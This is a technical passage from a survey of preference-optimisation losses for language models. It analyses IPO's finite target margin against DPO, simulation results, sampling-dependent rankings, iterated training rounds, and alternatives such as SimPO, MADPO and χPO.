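Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, warn that the target, 1/(2β), can be arbitrarily large, which can make the gradients large enough to destabilise training. How serious this is depends partly on how the loss is scaled. In the form given above, the derivative at the start of training, where h = 0, is −1/β, or −100 when β = 0.01. The published version of the method multiplies the loss by β, which makes the initial derivative −1 for every β. Writing the loss as (βh − ½)², to match other direct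 alignment methods, multiplies it by β² and makes the initial derivative −β. All three forms have the same minimum, but under plain gradient descent a learning rate that suits one may be far too high or too low for another.

The same value of β can also give different targets in different papers. Tang and colleagues write the squared loss as (βh − 1)², which puts the target at 1/β. With β = 0.1, the target margin is 10 in their version and 5 in the version by Azar and colleagues.

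### Target margins for IPO and DPO

The case of two responses and a unanimous preference, in which DPO ignores β, shows the difference most clearly. Suppose that the reference policy and μ both give y₁ and y₂ a probability of 50%, and that everyone prefers y₁. Against an opponent drawn from μ, y₁ meets y₂ half the time and wins, and meets a copy of itself half the time, which counts as half a win. Its average win rate is therefore ¾, and that of y₂ is ¼. The optimal margin is their difference divided by β, or 1/(2β), so

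π(y₁) = σ( 1/(2β) ).

This is 0.51 for β = 10, 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.993 for β = 0.1. DPO's optimum is 1 in all three cases.

Hu and colleagues prove a more general version of this contrast. As β grows, IPO's optimal policy approaches the reference policy, and as β shrinks towards zero, it approaches a policy that always gives the same response. These limits hold for any preference probabilities, including 0 and 1. Hu and colleagues prove the same limits for DPO only when every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, which is never true of a dataset with one label per pair. Developers using IPO can therefore use β to control how far the policy moves from the reference policy, but the policy can still collapse onto one response if they set β too low.

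The table compares the two methods' targets, which are both finite when raters disagree. The first two result columns give the optimal βh when both methods use the same β. The last column gives the margin for IPO with a quarter of that β, still multiplied by DPO's β so that the numbers are comparable.

| Share of raters who prefer y₁ | DPO | IPO, same β | IPO, a quarter of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
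| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 | 1.96 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 | 2.00 |

At the same β, IPO's margin is about a quarter of DPO's even for a mild preference of 60%, where DPO's margin is also finite. An experiment that runs both methods at one value of β therefore compares different strengths of regularisation as well as different losses, with IPO the more strongly regularised. The last column removes most of that difference, and there the two margins nearly agree at 60%, are still close at 80%, and differ sharply only as the raters approach unanimity.

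The table also shows that IPO's target is almost the same for an overwhelming preference as for a unanimous one. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response 50%, the optimal probability of y₁ is 62.0% if 99% of raters prefer it and 62.2% if all of them do. For DPO, the same change raises the margin from 4.6 to infinity.

As a result, small samples do less damage. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer y₁ but the dataset contains a single label. IPO's margin is then +0.5/β with a probability of 80% and −0.5/β with a probability of 20%, whereas DPO's optimal margin would be plus or minus infinity. IPO's average margin is 0.3/β, exactly the margin that unlimited data would give. The two match for any p because the target is a linear function of the label. A single label still favours the wrong response one time in five, but the resulting error is finite and tends to average out over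 similar pairs.

### A target relative to the reference policy

The target 1/(2β) applies to the change in the log-odds since the start of training, so the final log-odds also depend on where they started. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the rejected response's log-probability under the reference policy exceeds the preferred response's by more than 1/(2β), a policy that meets IPO's target exactly still gives the rejected response the higher probability. With β = 0.1, this happens whenever the rejected response is more than e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the preferred one under the reference policy.

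For long responses, a ratio of 148 is not extreme. Over two hundred tokens, it requires an average difference in log-probability of only 0.025 per token, and the gap can be far larger if one response is much longer than the other. A developer who wants the policy to rank such pairs correctly needs a smaller β, which raises the target for all the other pairs. However, a KL penalty should produce some wrong rankings, because it reflects trust in the reference policy, and one rater's choice is weak evidence against that policy.

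Hu and colleagues raise the opposite problem, in which the reference policy is already right. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer y₁ and the reference policy already gives it odds of 4 to 1. With β = 1, IPO still adds 0.3 to the log-odds, which raises the odds to about 5.4 to 1. They prove that if any loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO improves the policy on prompts where the reference is poor, it must also move the policy on prompts where the reference is ideal and the preferences are the same. Their objection assumes that an ideal policy produces responses in proportion to their Bradley–Terry strengths. If the aim is to win as many comparisons as possible, moving further towards the preferred response is an improvement.

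*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO, like DPO, does not fix the probability of either response individually. If the preferred response becomes e¹⁰ times less likely and the rejected one e¹⁵ times less likely, the margin is 5, and with β = 0.1 the loss is zero. Almost all of the two responses' original probability has moved to other text.

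The proof that IPO has a unique optimum excludes this outcome only by assuming that μ covers every response the reference policy can produce. In an example from Azar and colleagues where this assumption fails, the dataset compares only the first two of three responses. The loss then fixes the ratio of those two responses' probabilities but not their sum, so a policy that gives the third response 98% probability can have the same loss as one that gives it 1%. Real preference datasets cover a tiny fraction of the text a language model can write, so the assumption never holds for actual training data.

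### Simulations with a few responses

Azar and colleagues tested the method on problems small enough for training to converge. The main one was the problem on which DPO always chose A. It has three responses and one comparison per pair, with A ranked above B and B above C. The policy was a softmax of three free numbers. They trained it separately with the DPO and IPO losses for 18,000 steps of Adam, using a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine comparisons drawn with replacement from the three. They repeated each run with ten random seeds, and the results barely varied.

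Unlike DPO, IPO did not become deterministic when β was large, and the larger β was, the closer the policy stayed to the reference.

The formula for IPO's optimum shows where its runs were heading. If the three responses are equally common in μ, their average win rates are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. The margin between neighbours is therefore 1/(3β), and the margin between A and C is 2/(3β). None of these equals the nominal target of 1/(2β), because no policy could meet that target for all three pairs. Margins add along a chain, so if A–B and B–C both reached 1/(2β), A–C would be at 1/β. The squared loss finds the best compromise. With a uniform reference policy, this gives the following probabilities:

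| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.5% | 33.3% | 32.2% |
| 1 | 44.8% | 32.1% | 23.0% |
| 0.1 | 96.4% | 3.4% | 0.1% |

In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu and colleagues repeated the simulation with uncertain preferences instead of unanimous ones. Raters preferred A to B 67% of the time, B to C 75% of the time and A to C 86% of the time, and the reference policy gave the responses probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. DPO and IPO both stayed near the reference policy when β was large and converged to always choosing A when β was 0.00001. The difference between the methods in the original simulation therefore came from the unanimous labels, as the theory predicts.

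A larger simulation by Azar and colleagues is closer to language-model fine-tuning because most of its pairs never appear in the data. It has 1,000 equally good responses, so every true preference probability is ½, and 1,000 comparisons between randomly chosen responses. Each response appears in only two comparisons on average, and nearly a quarter of the responses can be expected to lose at least once and never win. DPO reduced the probability of such responses to as little as e⁻⁵⁷ and concentrated probability on a few that had happened to win, and raising β did little to prevent this. IPO stayed close to the correct uniform policy when β was large, but it also moved far from it when β was small. In a version with 100 responses and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, both methods approached the uniform policy as the data grew, and IPO needed only a fraction as many comparisons as DPO.

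This test favours IPO by design. The correct policy is the reference policy, so whichever method moves less from it does better, and a method that ignored the labels would get a perfect result. The test shows that IPO is less easily misled by noise, but not that it learns more from real differences in quality.

These simulations show only that the two losses have the minima derived algebraically, and that an ordinary optimiser finds them. Azar and colleagues consider them sufficient to prove that IPO is better suited than DPO to learning from sampled preferences, and leave tests on language models to future work. But the policy consists of three free numbers, so it cannot generalise from similarities between responses, and the simulations include no measure of quality apart from the preferences themselves.

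The amount of training also differs greatly. In 18,000 steps with batches of nine, the policy saw each of the three comparisons about 54,000 times, whereas Hu and colleagues trained their language models on each comparison once. A loss's minimum is a weaker guide to a policy trained so briefly. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that with early stopping, weight decay or any other constraint on the policy, DPO and the two-stage method can have different optima even when they would otherwise agree. In a three-response simulation, the distance between the two resulting policies grew with the strength of a penalty that mimics weight decay. Hu, He and Wipf expect the derivation of IPO to be vulnerable in the same way, since it too assumes that the policy can take any form.

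IPO's finite target is more relevant to real training than DPO's infinite one because a language model can reach it. With β = 0.1 the target is a margin of 5, and the DPO runs that Kruzhilov reported had average margins between 15 and 152 on held-out data. If the margin grew as easily in an IPO run, it would reach the target and stop growing, whereas in a DPO run it stops growing only when the gradients fade or the developer ends the training.

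## What identity preference optimisation maximises, and where it falls short

A target that training can reach is useful only if developers want the policy that meets it. IPO's optimal policy is the best compromise between a high average win rate and a low KL divergence. Azar and colleagues present IPO as a way to learn from pairwise preferences without replacing them with pointwise rewards. IPO avoids the Bradley–Terry assumption, but its optimum still depends on one score per response.

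### The average win rate as a pointwise reward

The average win rate p(y ≻ μ) gives each response a single score. Ordinary reinforcement learning with this score as the reward and the same KL penalty would have the same optimum as IPO. IPO drops only the assumption that the difference between two responses' scores predicts how often one beats the other.

IPO therefore cannot represent a cycle any better than a Bradley–Terry model can. In the earlier example, where two thirds of raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each response has an average win rate of 50% if all three are equally common in μ, and IPO leaves the policy unchanged from the reference. If A makes up half of the samples and B and C a quarter each, the average win rates become 50% for A, 46% for B and 54% for C. IPO then favours C, because most raters prefer it to A, the most common response.

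IPO's reward for a response depends on which responses are sampled for comparison, even when the Bradley–Terry model is true. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's optimum, by contrast, is the same for every sampling distribution if and only if preferences follow that model. Suppose A has a Bradley–Terry score of 6, B a score of 5 and a poor response a score of 0, so that 73% of raters prefer A to B and almost all prefer either one to the poor response. With β = 0.1, DPO's optimal margin between A and B is 10 whatever the sampling. IPO's is 0.27 if 90% of the samples are the poor response and 2.1 if only 10% are (with A and B equally common in both cases). Chen and colleagues prove that when preferences have this pattern, with a few good responses and a long tail of poor ones, sampling better responses more often widens IPO's margins between the good ones.

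Whether this is a defect depends on the aim. If the policy only has to beat μ, and μ produces mostly poor responses, the choice between A and B hardly matters and a small margin is correct. But it is a problem for a developer who wants the policy to reflect how much better A is than B, because the margin also depends on the quality of the other responses in the dataset.

Azar and colleagues also argue that their objective removes the need for a reward model to generalise to responses unlike its training data. IPO has no reward model, but its loss is computed only on responses in the dataset, so the policy itself must generalise to other responses.

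### The same order as DPO, with different spacing

When DPO has a finite optimum, its fitted scores reproduce each response's average win rate, so they rank responses by it. IPO's optimum ranks the changes in log-probability by the same quantity. Given the same μ, the two methods therefore shift responses away from the reference in the same order, and differ only in the size of the shifts. (The final probabilities can still rank differently if the reference policy is not uniform, because a large shift may overcome the reference's preference where a small one does not.)

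Azar and colleagues report an experiment that seems to contradict this. The experiment uses four responses and a uniform reference policy. The table shows the published preference probabilities, the average win rates under uniform sampling, and the resulting optimal probabilities for β = 0.1.

| Response | Against y₁ | Against y₂ | Against y₃ | Against y₄ | Average win rate | IPO optimum | DPO optimum |
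|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4975 | 11.7% | 0.02% |
| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3775 | 3.5% | under 0.01% |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 6.4% | under 0.01% |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.6875 | 78.3% | 99.98% |

The first three responses form a cycle, and y₄ beats each of them 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that with β = 0.1, IPO picks y₄ and DPO picks y₁. They say the 99% preference for y₁ over y₂ heavily skews DPO's result in y₁'s favour.

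The result for DPO does not follow from the published matrix. Under uniform sampling, both optima put y₄ first. Even if y₁ beat y₂ every time, y₁'s average win rate would be only 0.5, far below y₄'s. The explanation also fails for a policy that maximises average log-odds, an objective that differs from DPO's when the Bradley–Terry model is false. The average log-odds are 0.60 for y₁ and 0.82 for y₄, and y₁ would need to beat y₂ about 99.6% of the time to match y₄.

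A different sampling distribution would not explain the difference either. y₁ would overtake y₄ only if y₂ made up more than half of the samples, and IPO would then favour y₁ too. Uneven numbers of comparisons per pair, unfinished training or a misprint in the matrix could account for the published result, but the description of the experiment omits how the comparisons were drawn. The example therefore does not show that the two objectives favour different responses.

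In this example, DPO's margins are between 4.2 and 4.5 times IPO's for every pair of neighbours in the ranking, so DPO with β = 0.44 would produce almost the same policy as IPO with β = 0.1. The two methods differ much more when some responses win or lose nearly all their comparisons.

### How sampling changes the ranking

Voting theorists call a response that beats every rival a *Condorcet winner*. Chen and colleagues prove that for any fixed sampling distribution, there are preferences for which IPO ranks another response above the Condorcet winner. They assume a uniform reference policy, so the ranking comes from the preferences alone. In their example with three equally common responses, A beats B and C 58% of the time each, and B beats C 92% of the time. B's average win rate is 61% and A's is 56%, so IPO ranks B first.

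Choosing the sampling distribution to suit the preferences can fix this. If nearly all the samples are copies of the Condorcet winner, its average win rate is close to one half and every rival's is lower. A less extreme distribution is enough in the example, where A comes first whenever C makes up less than 20% of the samples. When no response beats all the others, there is still a smallest group whose members each beat every response outside it. Chen and colleagues prove that some sampling distribution ranks the whole group above the rest.

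However, a developer has to know something about the preferences before choosing how to sample. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating these preferences from earlier comparisons, but leave a procedure to future work. They also argue that the required distributions are plausible, because well-trained models already produce good responses more often than a uniform sampler would.

IPO can rank responses in the wrong order, and its ranking depends on how responses are sampled. In one construction, the best response narrowly beats each rival, while every other response almost always beats those below it. IPO can then rank the best response anywhere from first to second-last, depending on the sampling. For some preferences without any cycle, no sampling distribution gives the correct order throughout. In one case with four responses, the top two stay in order only if they are sampled more than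 the bottom two, but the bottom two stay in order only if they are sampled more than the top two.

IPO preserves the order under every sampling distribution if preferences are *strongly transitive*. This means that whenever A ranks above B and B above C, raters prefer A to C at least as often as they prefer A to B or B to C. A higher-ranked response is then preferred over any given alternative at least as often as a lower-ranked one is, so changing the sampling distribution cannot reverse their order. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models both satisfy this condition.

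Preferences can violate it when they depend on how easy a difference is to see. In the earlier example of a corrected typo, raters prefer A to B 95% of the time, B to C 50% and A to C 51%. With equal sampling, C's average win rate is 50% and B's is 35%. Raters like B and C equally, but IPO pushes B well below C because the dataset happens to include B's corrected version.

### Repeated rounds

Developers often train in rounds, using responses from the latest policy for the next comparisons and sometimes replacing the reference policy too. Chen and colleagues study this by applying IPO's exact optimum repeatedly. With β as the strength of the KL penalty, their update is

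π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−α) · π_t(y)^α · exp( p(y ≻ μ_t)/β ).

Here α controls how closely the reference follows the current policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for one replaced every round. A share λ of the responses in μ_t comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed distribution.

With cyclic preferences, the policy can keep moving in circles. When it favours A, most opponents in the next dataset are A, so C has the highest average win rate. The next policy favours C, which makes B the best reply, and B in turn makes way for A. Suppose that the fixed distribution and the original reference are uniform, and that each response beats the next with probability ½ + a. Chen and colleagues prove that the uniform policy is then unstable if

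α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

With two-thirds majorities, a fixed reference and all responses from the current policy, this happens when β is below about 0.096. If the reference is replaced every round, it happens for every β. The uniform policy is the Nash equilibrium of this game, but repeated IPO does not reach it because each round moves fully to the best reply to the previous policy.

A larger β, more data from a fixed source and a more stable reference all help. Chen and colleagues prove convergence for any preferences among K responses if β exceeds λ(K − 1)/(4(1 − α)). This bound is sufficient but not necessary, and a language model can write so many responses that the bound gives no usable value of β.

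With strongly transitive preferences, the policy can collapse onto one response. Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and 60% of raters prefer A. A's average win rate is always 10 points higher than B's, so a single round of IPO adds 0.1/β to the log-odds of A. If each round's policy becomes the next round's reference, these additions accumulate. With β = 1, the log-odds grow by 0.3 after three rounds and by 10 after a hundred. A policy that started evenly split then gives A a probability above 99.99%. IPO's finite target therefore limits how far the policy moves in each round without limiting the total over many rounds.

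Keeping the original model as part of the reference prevents complete collapse. Any policy the process converges to satisfies the ordinary IPO formula with β(1 − α) in place of β. Setting α = 0.9 therefore makes the long-run penalty ten times weaker for the same β.

Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on preferences built from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. Each response in HelpSteer has ratings on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. They took four responses per prompt, and for each pair of responses they chose one quality at random and applied the logistic function to the difference in ratings to get a preference probability. Of the 7,497 resulting sets of preferences, 4,924 were strongly transitive and 118 were cyclic. They excluded the rest, about a third, because the order of the responses in those sets can depend on the sampling.

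They ran the update 3,000 times on each set, starting from a uniform policy. On cyclic preferences, the average size of the fluctuations increased with α and with λ/β, though it varied widely between sets. On strongly transitive preferences, increasing either quantity drove the policy's entropy (a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability) close to zero. In further runs on one example of each type, they estimated every preference probability from only five simulated comparisons and saw the same patterns. They also found similar behaviour for DPO.

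Chen and colleagues simulated a formula and did not train a language model. The number of cyclic sets, 118, depends on how the qualities were randomly chosen, so it is not evidence of how often people's preferences are cyclic. The simulations do show that the instability also occurs outside the symmetrical example in the proof.

### One target for every pair

IPO assigns the same target to every comparison, whether the preferred response is slightly or vastly better. In *Margin Adaptive DPO*, Rho (2025) objects that this magnifies weak preferences and shrinks strong ones. The target for βh is always ½, which corresponds to a 62% preference under the Bradley–Terry model. A 55% preference has a true score gap of only 0.2, which IPO more than doubles, while a 95% preference has a gap of 2.9, which IPO cuts to about a sixth.

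The complaint about weak preferences holds only if the policy fits each label separately. If the data contain repeated labels for a pair, or similar pairs that the policy treats alike, the margin h settles at (p − ½)/β. Then βh is 0.05 for the 55% preference and 0.45 for the 95% one, both below their score gaps. When the policy fits each label separately, DPO magnifies weak preferences far more than IPO does, because its target margin for each label is infinite.

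IPO still damps strong preferences in both cases, as it is designed to. This helps when raters agree only because a difference is obvious, but it discards useful information when they agree because one response is dangerous or completely wrong. A single label cannot distinguish between these two reasons for agreement because it does not record how strong the preference is. Giving pairs different targets therefore requires another source of information, such as the reward model that Rho uses to adjust the training signal for each pair.

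### Pairs that stay misranked

Because IPO's target is relative to the reference policy, a policy can meet it exactly and still rank a pair wrongly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, which proves this, also shows when a low loss does guarantee the right ranking. The answer depends on the reference policy's log-ratio,

c = log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ).

Let c be the reference model's log-probability of the preferred response minus its log-probability of the rejected one, and let β be the regularisation strength. If c is below −1/(2β), the trained model still misranks the pair at zero loss. If c is above that value, any loss on the pair below (c + 1/(2β))² ensures the right ranking. With β = 0.1 and c = −3, for example, any loss below 4 is enough.

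A difference in length can easily leave the preferred response less likely than the rejected one even when IPO's target is met. Suppose the preferred response is 20 tokens longer and every token has a log-probability of about −1. The reference policy makes the preferred response about e²⁰ times less likely than the rejected one. Meeting IPO's target with β = 0.1 reduces this factor to e¹⁵, and reversing the ranking would take a β below 0.025.

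Reference policies already get many rankings wrong. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* tested 14 open models, some of them already preference-tuned, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of human comparisons. The models gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 45.5% to 46.7% of the test pairs. When the probabilities were adjusted for length, the range was 49.5% to 52.9%, about what guessing would achieve. By the time a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO reached its lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs it originally misranked.

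Misranking matters less than these figures suggest. A user sees one response sampled from the policy, which never has to choose between the two in the dataset. An excellent long answer can be less likely in its exact wording than a short one, because there are many more ways to write it. The paper does not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, but its result shows that a policy can meet IPO's target without learning to prefer the chosen response. The policy only has to favour that response more than the reference policy did.

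### What a finite margin leaves uncontrolled

IPO does not control the KL divergence from the reference policy, although Azar and colleagues write that it always regularises its solution towards that policy by controlling the margin. Their own example, in which the dataset compares only two of three responses, shows the problem. If the reference policy is uniform and raters like the two compared responses equally, the reference policy minimises the IPO loss, but so does a policy that gives the third response a probability of 98% and the others 1% each. That policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.99.

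This limitation comes from the data as much as from the loss, because no comparison includes the third response. DPO has the same problem. Reinforcement learning with an explicit KL penalty would detect the shift, because it computes the penalty on responses the policy generates. With IPO, a developer can collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, so that responses that have become likely also appear in the training data. This introduces the risks of repeated rounds of data collection and training, although a large β and a fixed reference reduce them.

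Lowering β causes another practical problem because it enlarges the initial gradient of the unscaled loss. Multiplying the loss by β, as Azar and colleagues do, prevents this but slows convergence. If we run plain gradient descent on a single pair and treat the length of the margin's gradient as constant, the unscaled loss brings the margin to 90% of its target in the same number of steps for every β. The loss multiplied by β takes ten times as many steps with β = 0.01 as with β = 0.1.

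A developer can compensate for a constant factor in the gradient by changing the learning rate, and Adam largely cancels such factors anyway, but neither changes how far the policy has to move. With β = 0.01 the target margin is 50, and a short training run may end well before reaching it. If so, the length of the run limits the margin, as it does for DPO, and the finite target has little effect.

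## Other objectives that limit the margin or learn from single responses

Besides using a squared loss, developers can keep the margin from growing without limit by choosing a differently shaped loss, setting a different target for each pair or penalising the policy's probabilities directly. They can also learn from responses that raters judged one at a time instead of in pairs.

### The shape of the loss

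Tang and colleagues treat a comparison as a classification problem in which the classifier predicts which of two responses wins. Statisticians train such classifiers by minimising a function g that is high for confident mistakes and low for correct predictions. Any such function that slopes downwards at z = 0 gives a preference loss g(βh), where z = βh is the scaled margin. DPO uses the logistic function and IPO the squared one. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), another early direct alignment method, uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z), which comes from support vector machines.

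Two variants modify the logistic curve. *Label smoothing* assumes that a share ε of the labels are wrong and minimises

−(1 − ε) log σ(z) − ε log σ(−z).

With a fixed offset γ, the loss is −log σ(z − γ), so the gap z must be larger before the loss becomes small. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) is a widely used method with such an offset.

The table gives the slope g'(z) of each loss for a pair with one label, with ε = 0.1 and γ = 1. Gradient descent widens the margin where the slope is negative and narrows it where the slope is positive. With β = 0.1, the three values of z correspond to margins h of 1, 20 and 100.

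| Loss | z = 0.1 | z = 2 | z = 10 | Where widening ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | −0.48 | −0.12 | −0.00005 | Never |
| Logistic with offset | −0.71 | −0.27 | −0.0001 | Never |
| Logistic with smoothed labels | −0.38 | −0.02 | +0.10 | Reverses at 2.2 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | −1 | 0 | 0 | Stops at 1 |
| Squared (IPO) | −0.80 | +3 | +19 | Reverses at 0.5 |

An offset therefore doesn't limit the margin. It only delays the point at which the gradient fades.

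Smoothing creates a finite target at z = log((1 − ε)/ε). It corrects margins that overshoot this target more gently than the squared loss does, because its slope never exceeds ε, however large the overshoot. To lower the target to IPO's ½, a developer would have to assume that 38% of the labels are wrong.

The hinge loss stops increasing z at 1 but never lowers it. If training on one pair raises z for a similar pair to 5, it stays there. The target also doesn't depend on how strongly raters agree. When a share p of them prefers y₁, the slope of the expected loss between z = −1 and z = 1 is 1 − 2p, which is negative whenever p > 1/2. The best value of z is therefore 1 whether 60% or 99% of raters prefer y₁, whereas the logistic and squared losses set a lower target for the weaker preference.

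SimPO also replaces the margin h with the difference in average log-probability per token,

log π(y_w|x)/|y_w| − log π(y_l|x)/|y_l|,

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. It multiplies this gap by a scale, which papers call β although SimPO has no KL penalty. *GAW-PO* (2026), which compares several losses on one training recipe, uses a scale of 10 and an offset of 3. The slope is then −0.5 when the preferred response is ahead by 0.3 per token, and −0.007 when it is ahead by 0.8. A pair that the starting model already ranks correctly by a wide gap gets almost no gradient, whereas DPO and IPO start every pair at h = 0 and push them all equally. But since the reference policy does not appear in SimPO's loss, nothing in that loss keeps the policy near its starting point.

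The choice of curve matters less while margins are small. Tang and colleagues expand the loss around zero:

g(βh) ≈ g(0) + g'(0)·βh + ½g''(0)·β²h².

The linear term widens the margin and the quadratic term limits it, so a smooth loss behaves at first like a squared loss, with a regularisation strength proportional to β·|g''(0)/g'(0)|. The ratio |g''(0)/g'(0)| is ½ for DPO and 2 for IPO, so DPO initially acts like IPO with β a quarter as large. This is why IPO with β/4 nearly matched DPO's margin for a 60% preference in the earlier comparison.

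### A separate target for each pair

A single ε or γ, like IPO's single target, is the same for every pair, however strong the preference. Several methods use other information to treat pairs differently.

Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, gets this information from a learned preference model, whose predictions replace the hard win-or-loss labels. Like the soft labels for graded comparisons, these predictions give a pair a finite target even if the dataset has only one label for it. Zhang proves a tighter error bound than for DPO with hard labels, because the predictions vary less than single labels do. The quality of the targets depends on the model's calibration, and a model that predicted only probabilities of 0 or 1 would bring back DPO's unbounded margins.

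Rho's margin-adaptive DPO (MADPO) keeps the hard labels and uses a reward model to weight each pair. Let Δ be the reward model's score for the labelled winner minus its score for the loser. The loss is

−w(Δ) · log σ(βh), with w(Δ) = σ(cΔ)/σ(Δ).

The coefficient c is above 1 when the two scores are close and below 1 when they differ by more than a threshold τ, except that c is 1 when the labelled winner scores lower by τ or more.

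Suppose that labels follow the reward model's predictions. For pairs with a gap below τ, the expected loss then has its minimum at βh = cΔ, so MADPO exaggerates small differences. Rho states the same formula for easy pairs, where it would shrink the target, but the exception prevents this. Take Δ = 8 and c = ½. A target of 4 would require a weight of about 54 on the rare labels that contradict the reward model, and the exception caps that weight at 1. The minimum is then at

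βh = log( σ(cΔ)/σ(−Δ) ),

which is 7.98. The reduction can never exceed log 2, or about 0.7. If a pair has only one label, its weight is just a constant multiplying DPO's loss, and the margin has no finite target at all.

The weights also filter labels, which may explain much of MADPO's success. With c = 4, a label that agrees with the reward model by Δ = 1 has a weight of 1.34, and a label that disagrees by the same amount has a weight of 0.07. This removes noise where the reward model is right, but reinforces the reward model's errors where it is wrong.

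Rho fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and used a language model to judge the summaries. MADPO's net win rate (win rate minus loss rate) was 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO, and 2 to 11 points against β-DPO, a method that adapts β to each batch. Rho also tested the two halves of the weighting separately against the model before preference training. Amplifying close pairs gave a net win rate of 80 to 83 points and dampening easy pairs gave 48 to 52, compared with 42 to 45 for plain DPO. Most of the benefit therefore came from amplifying close pairs.

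MADPO beat IPO by 65 to 68 points, but this result is harder to interpret because Rho chose β for both DPO and IPO from the same three values (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). IPO regularises about four times as strongly as DPO at the same β, so an equivalent range for IPO would have run from 0.0025 to 0.025.

*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) uses no reward model and derives the offset from the policy's scores. It starts from SimPO and computes the mean and standard deviation of the scaled gap z in each batch. Pairs above the mean get no offset, while for pairs below it the offset grows exponentially with the distance from the mean, so training concentrates on the pairs that the policy ranks worst.

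A pair's offset thus depends on the other pairs in its batch, and it jumps at the mean. Suppose the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1 and the scale is 3, the value that worked best in one of the paper's experiments. A pair at 1.99 has a slope of −0.74, and one at 2.01 has a slope of −0.12. If the mean is negative, which can happen early in training, the formula gives the offset to the better-ranked pairs instead.

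AMaPO's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 1.4 to 4.4 points above SimPO's for four models. It is unclear how much the full rule contributes. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three of four simplified versions had higher win rates than the complete method (47.1% to 48.6%, compared with 46.1%), although they did slightly worse on a second benchmark. On the Llama-3-8B base model, every simplification lowered the win rate.

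Human judgements can also supply the strength of a preference. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose showing a rater two comparisons and asking which preference is stronger. If A's advantage over B is larger than C's over D, the current margin between C and D becomes the offset for A and B:

−log σ( βh(A, B) − βh(C, D) ).

The method treats the second margin as fixed when it computes the gradient, because otherwise training could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. This version was still unstable because the margins have no upper limit. Chittepu and colleagues therefore clip the offset at a chosen maximum and compute it with a slowly updated copy of the policy. The margin itself remains unbounded, since the logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

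Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B, with strength labels simulated from the numerical scores in UltraFeedback. When each preference appeared equally often as the stronger one, the policy identified the preferred response in test pairs about 8 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline. It even beat a version of DPO that used the true score gaps as offsets. Accuracy improved on weak preferences but fell somewhat on strong ones, and they warn that this can reduce the quality of the text the policy generates. Simulated labels are also perfectly consistent. Human labels may not be, because a rater would have to judge, for example, whether the gap in quality between two cooking answers is larger than the gap between two tax answers.

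### Penalties on the policy itself

The losses described so far depend only on responses in the dataset. In Tang and colleagues' expansion, the quadratic term penalises h² averaged over pairs from the dataset. The gradient of the KL divergence has the same form as the gradient of this term, except that it averages over responses from the current policy. The two penalties agree near the reference policy but can differ as the policy moves away from it. In Tang and colleagues' summarisation runs, they were well correlated when β was large, but the correlation weakened when β was small and the margins grew quickly.

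A loss on the margin alone can let the probabilities of individual responses fall. One remedy is to add a term that grows as a response becomes less likely. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) lists two examples. The original SLiC adds the cross-entropy −log π(y|x) for responses from the reference policy, and CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) adds it for preferred responses.

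χPO changes the penalty from which DPO follows. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) propose it in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Write ρ(y) for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). To the KL penalty, χPO adds a χ² penalty, β/2 times the average of (ρ − 1)² under the reference policy. Solving for the reward as in DPO gives

r(x, y) = β( ρ(y) + log ρ(y) ) + a constant for the prompt.

χPO puts the difference between two such expressions into DPO's logistic loss, after clipping it to a fixed range.

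The added ρ mainly affects responses that become much more likely. Suppose β = 0.1 and a response's reward exceeds the prompt's constant by 1. DPO's formula multiplies the response's probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, while χPO's multiplies it by 7.9, the solution of ρ + log ρ = 10. For responses that become much less likely, log ρ dominates and the two formulas nearly agree. The χ² penalty therefore limits how much probability a rare response can gain from an overestimated reward, but it does little to stop a rejected response's probability from falling towards zero.

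Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's shortfall in true reward, relative to any comparison policy, shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. How fast it shrinks depends on how well the data cover that one comparison policy, so the data need not cover every policy that training might reach. The guarantee assumes that:

- preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with bounded rewards;
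- the responses in the dataset come from the reference policy;
- the class of policies contains the optimum of the penalised objective;
- the reward differences implied by every policy in the class are bounded.

Agarwal and colleagues count χPO among several methods whose extra regularisation partly reduces DPO's tendency to move probability away from the data.

### Responses marked good or bad

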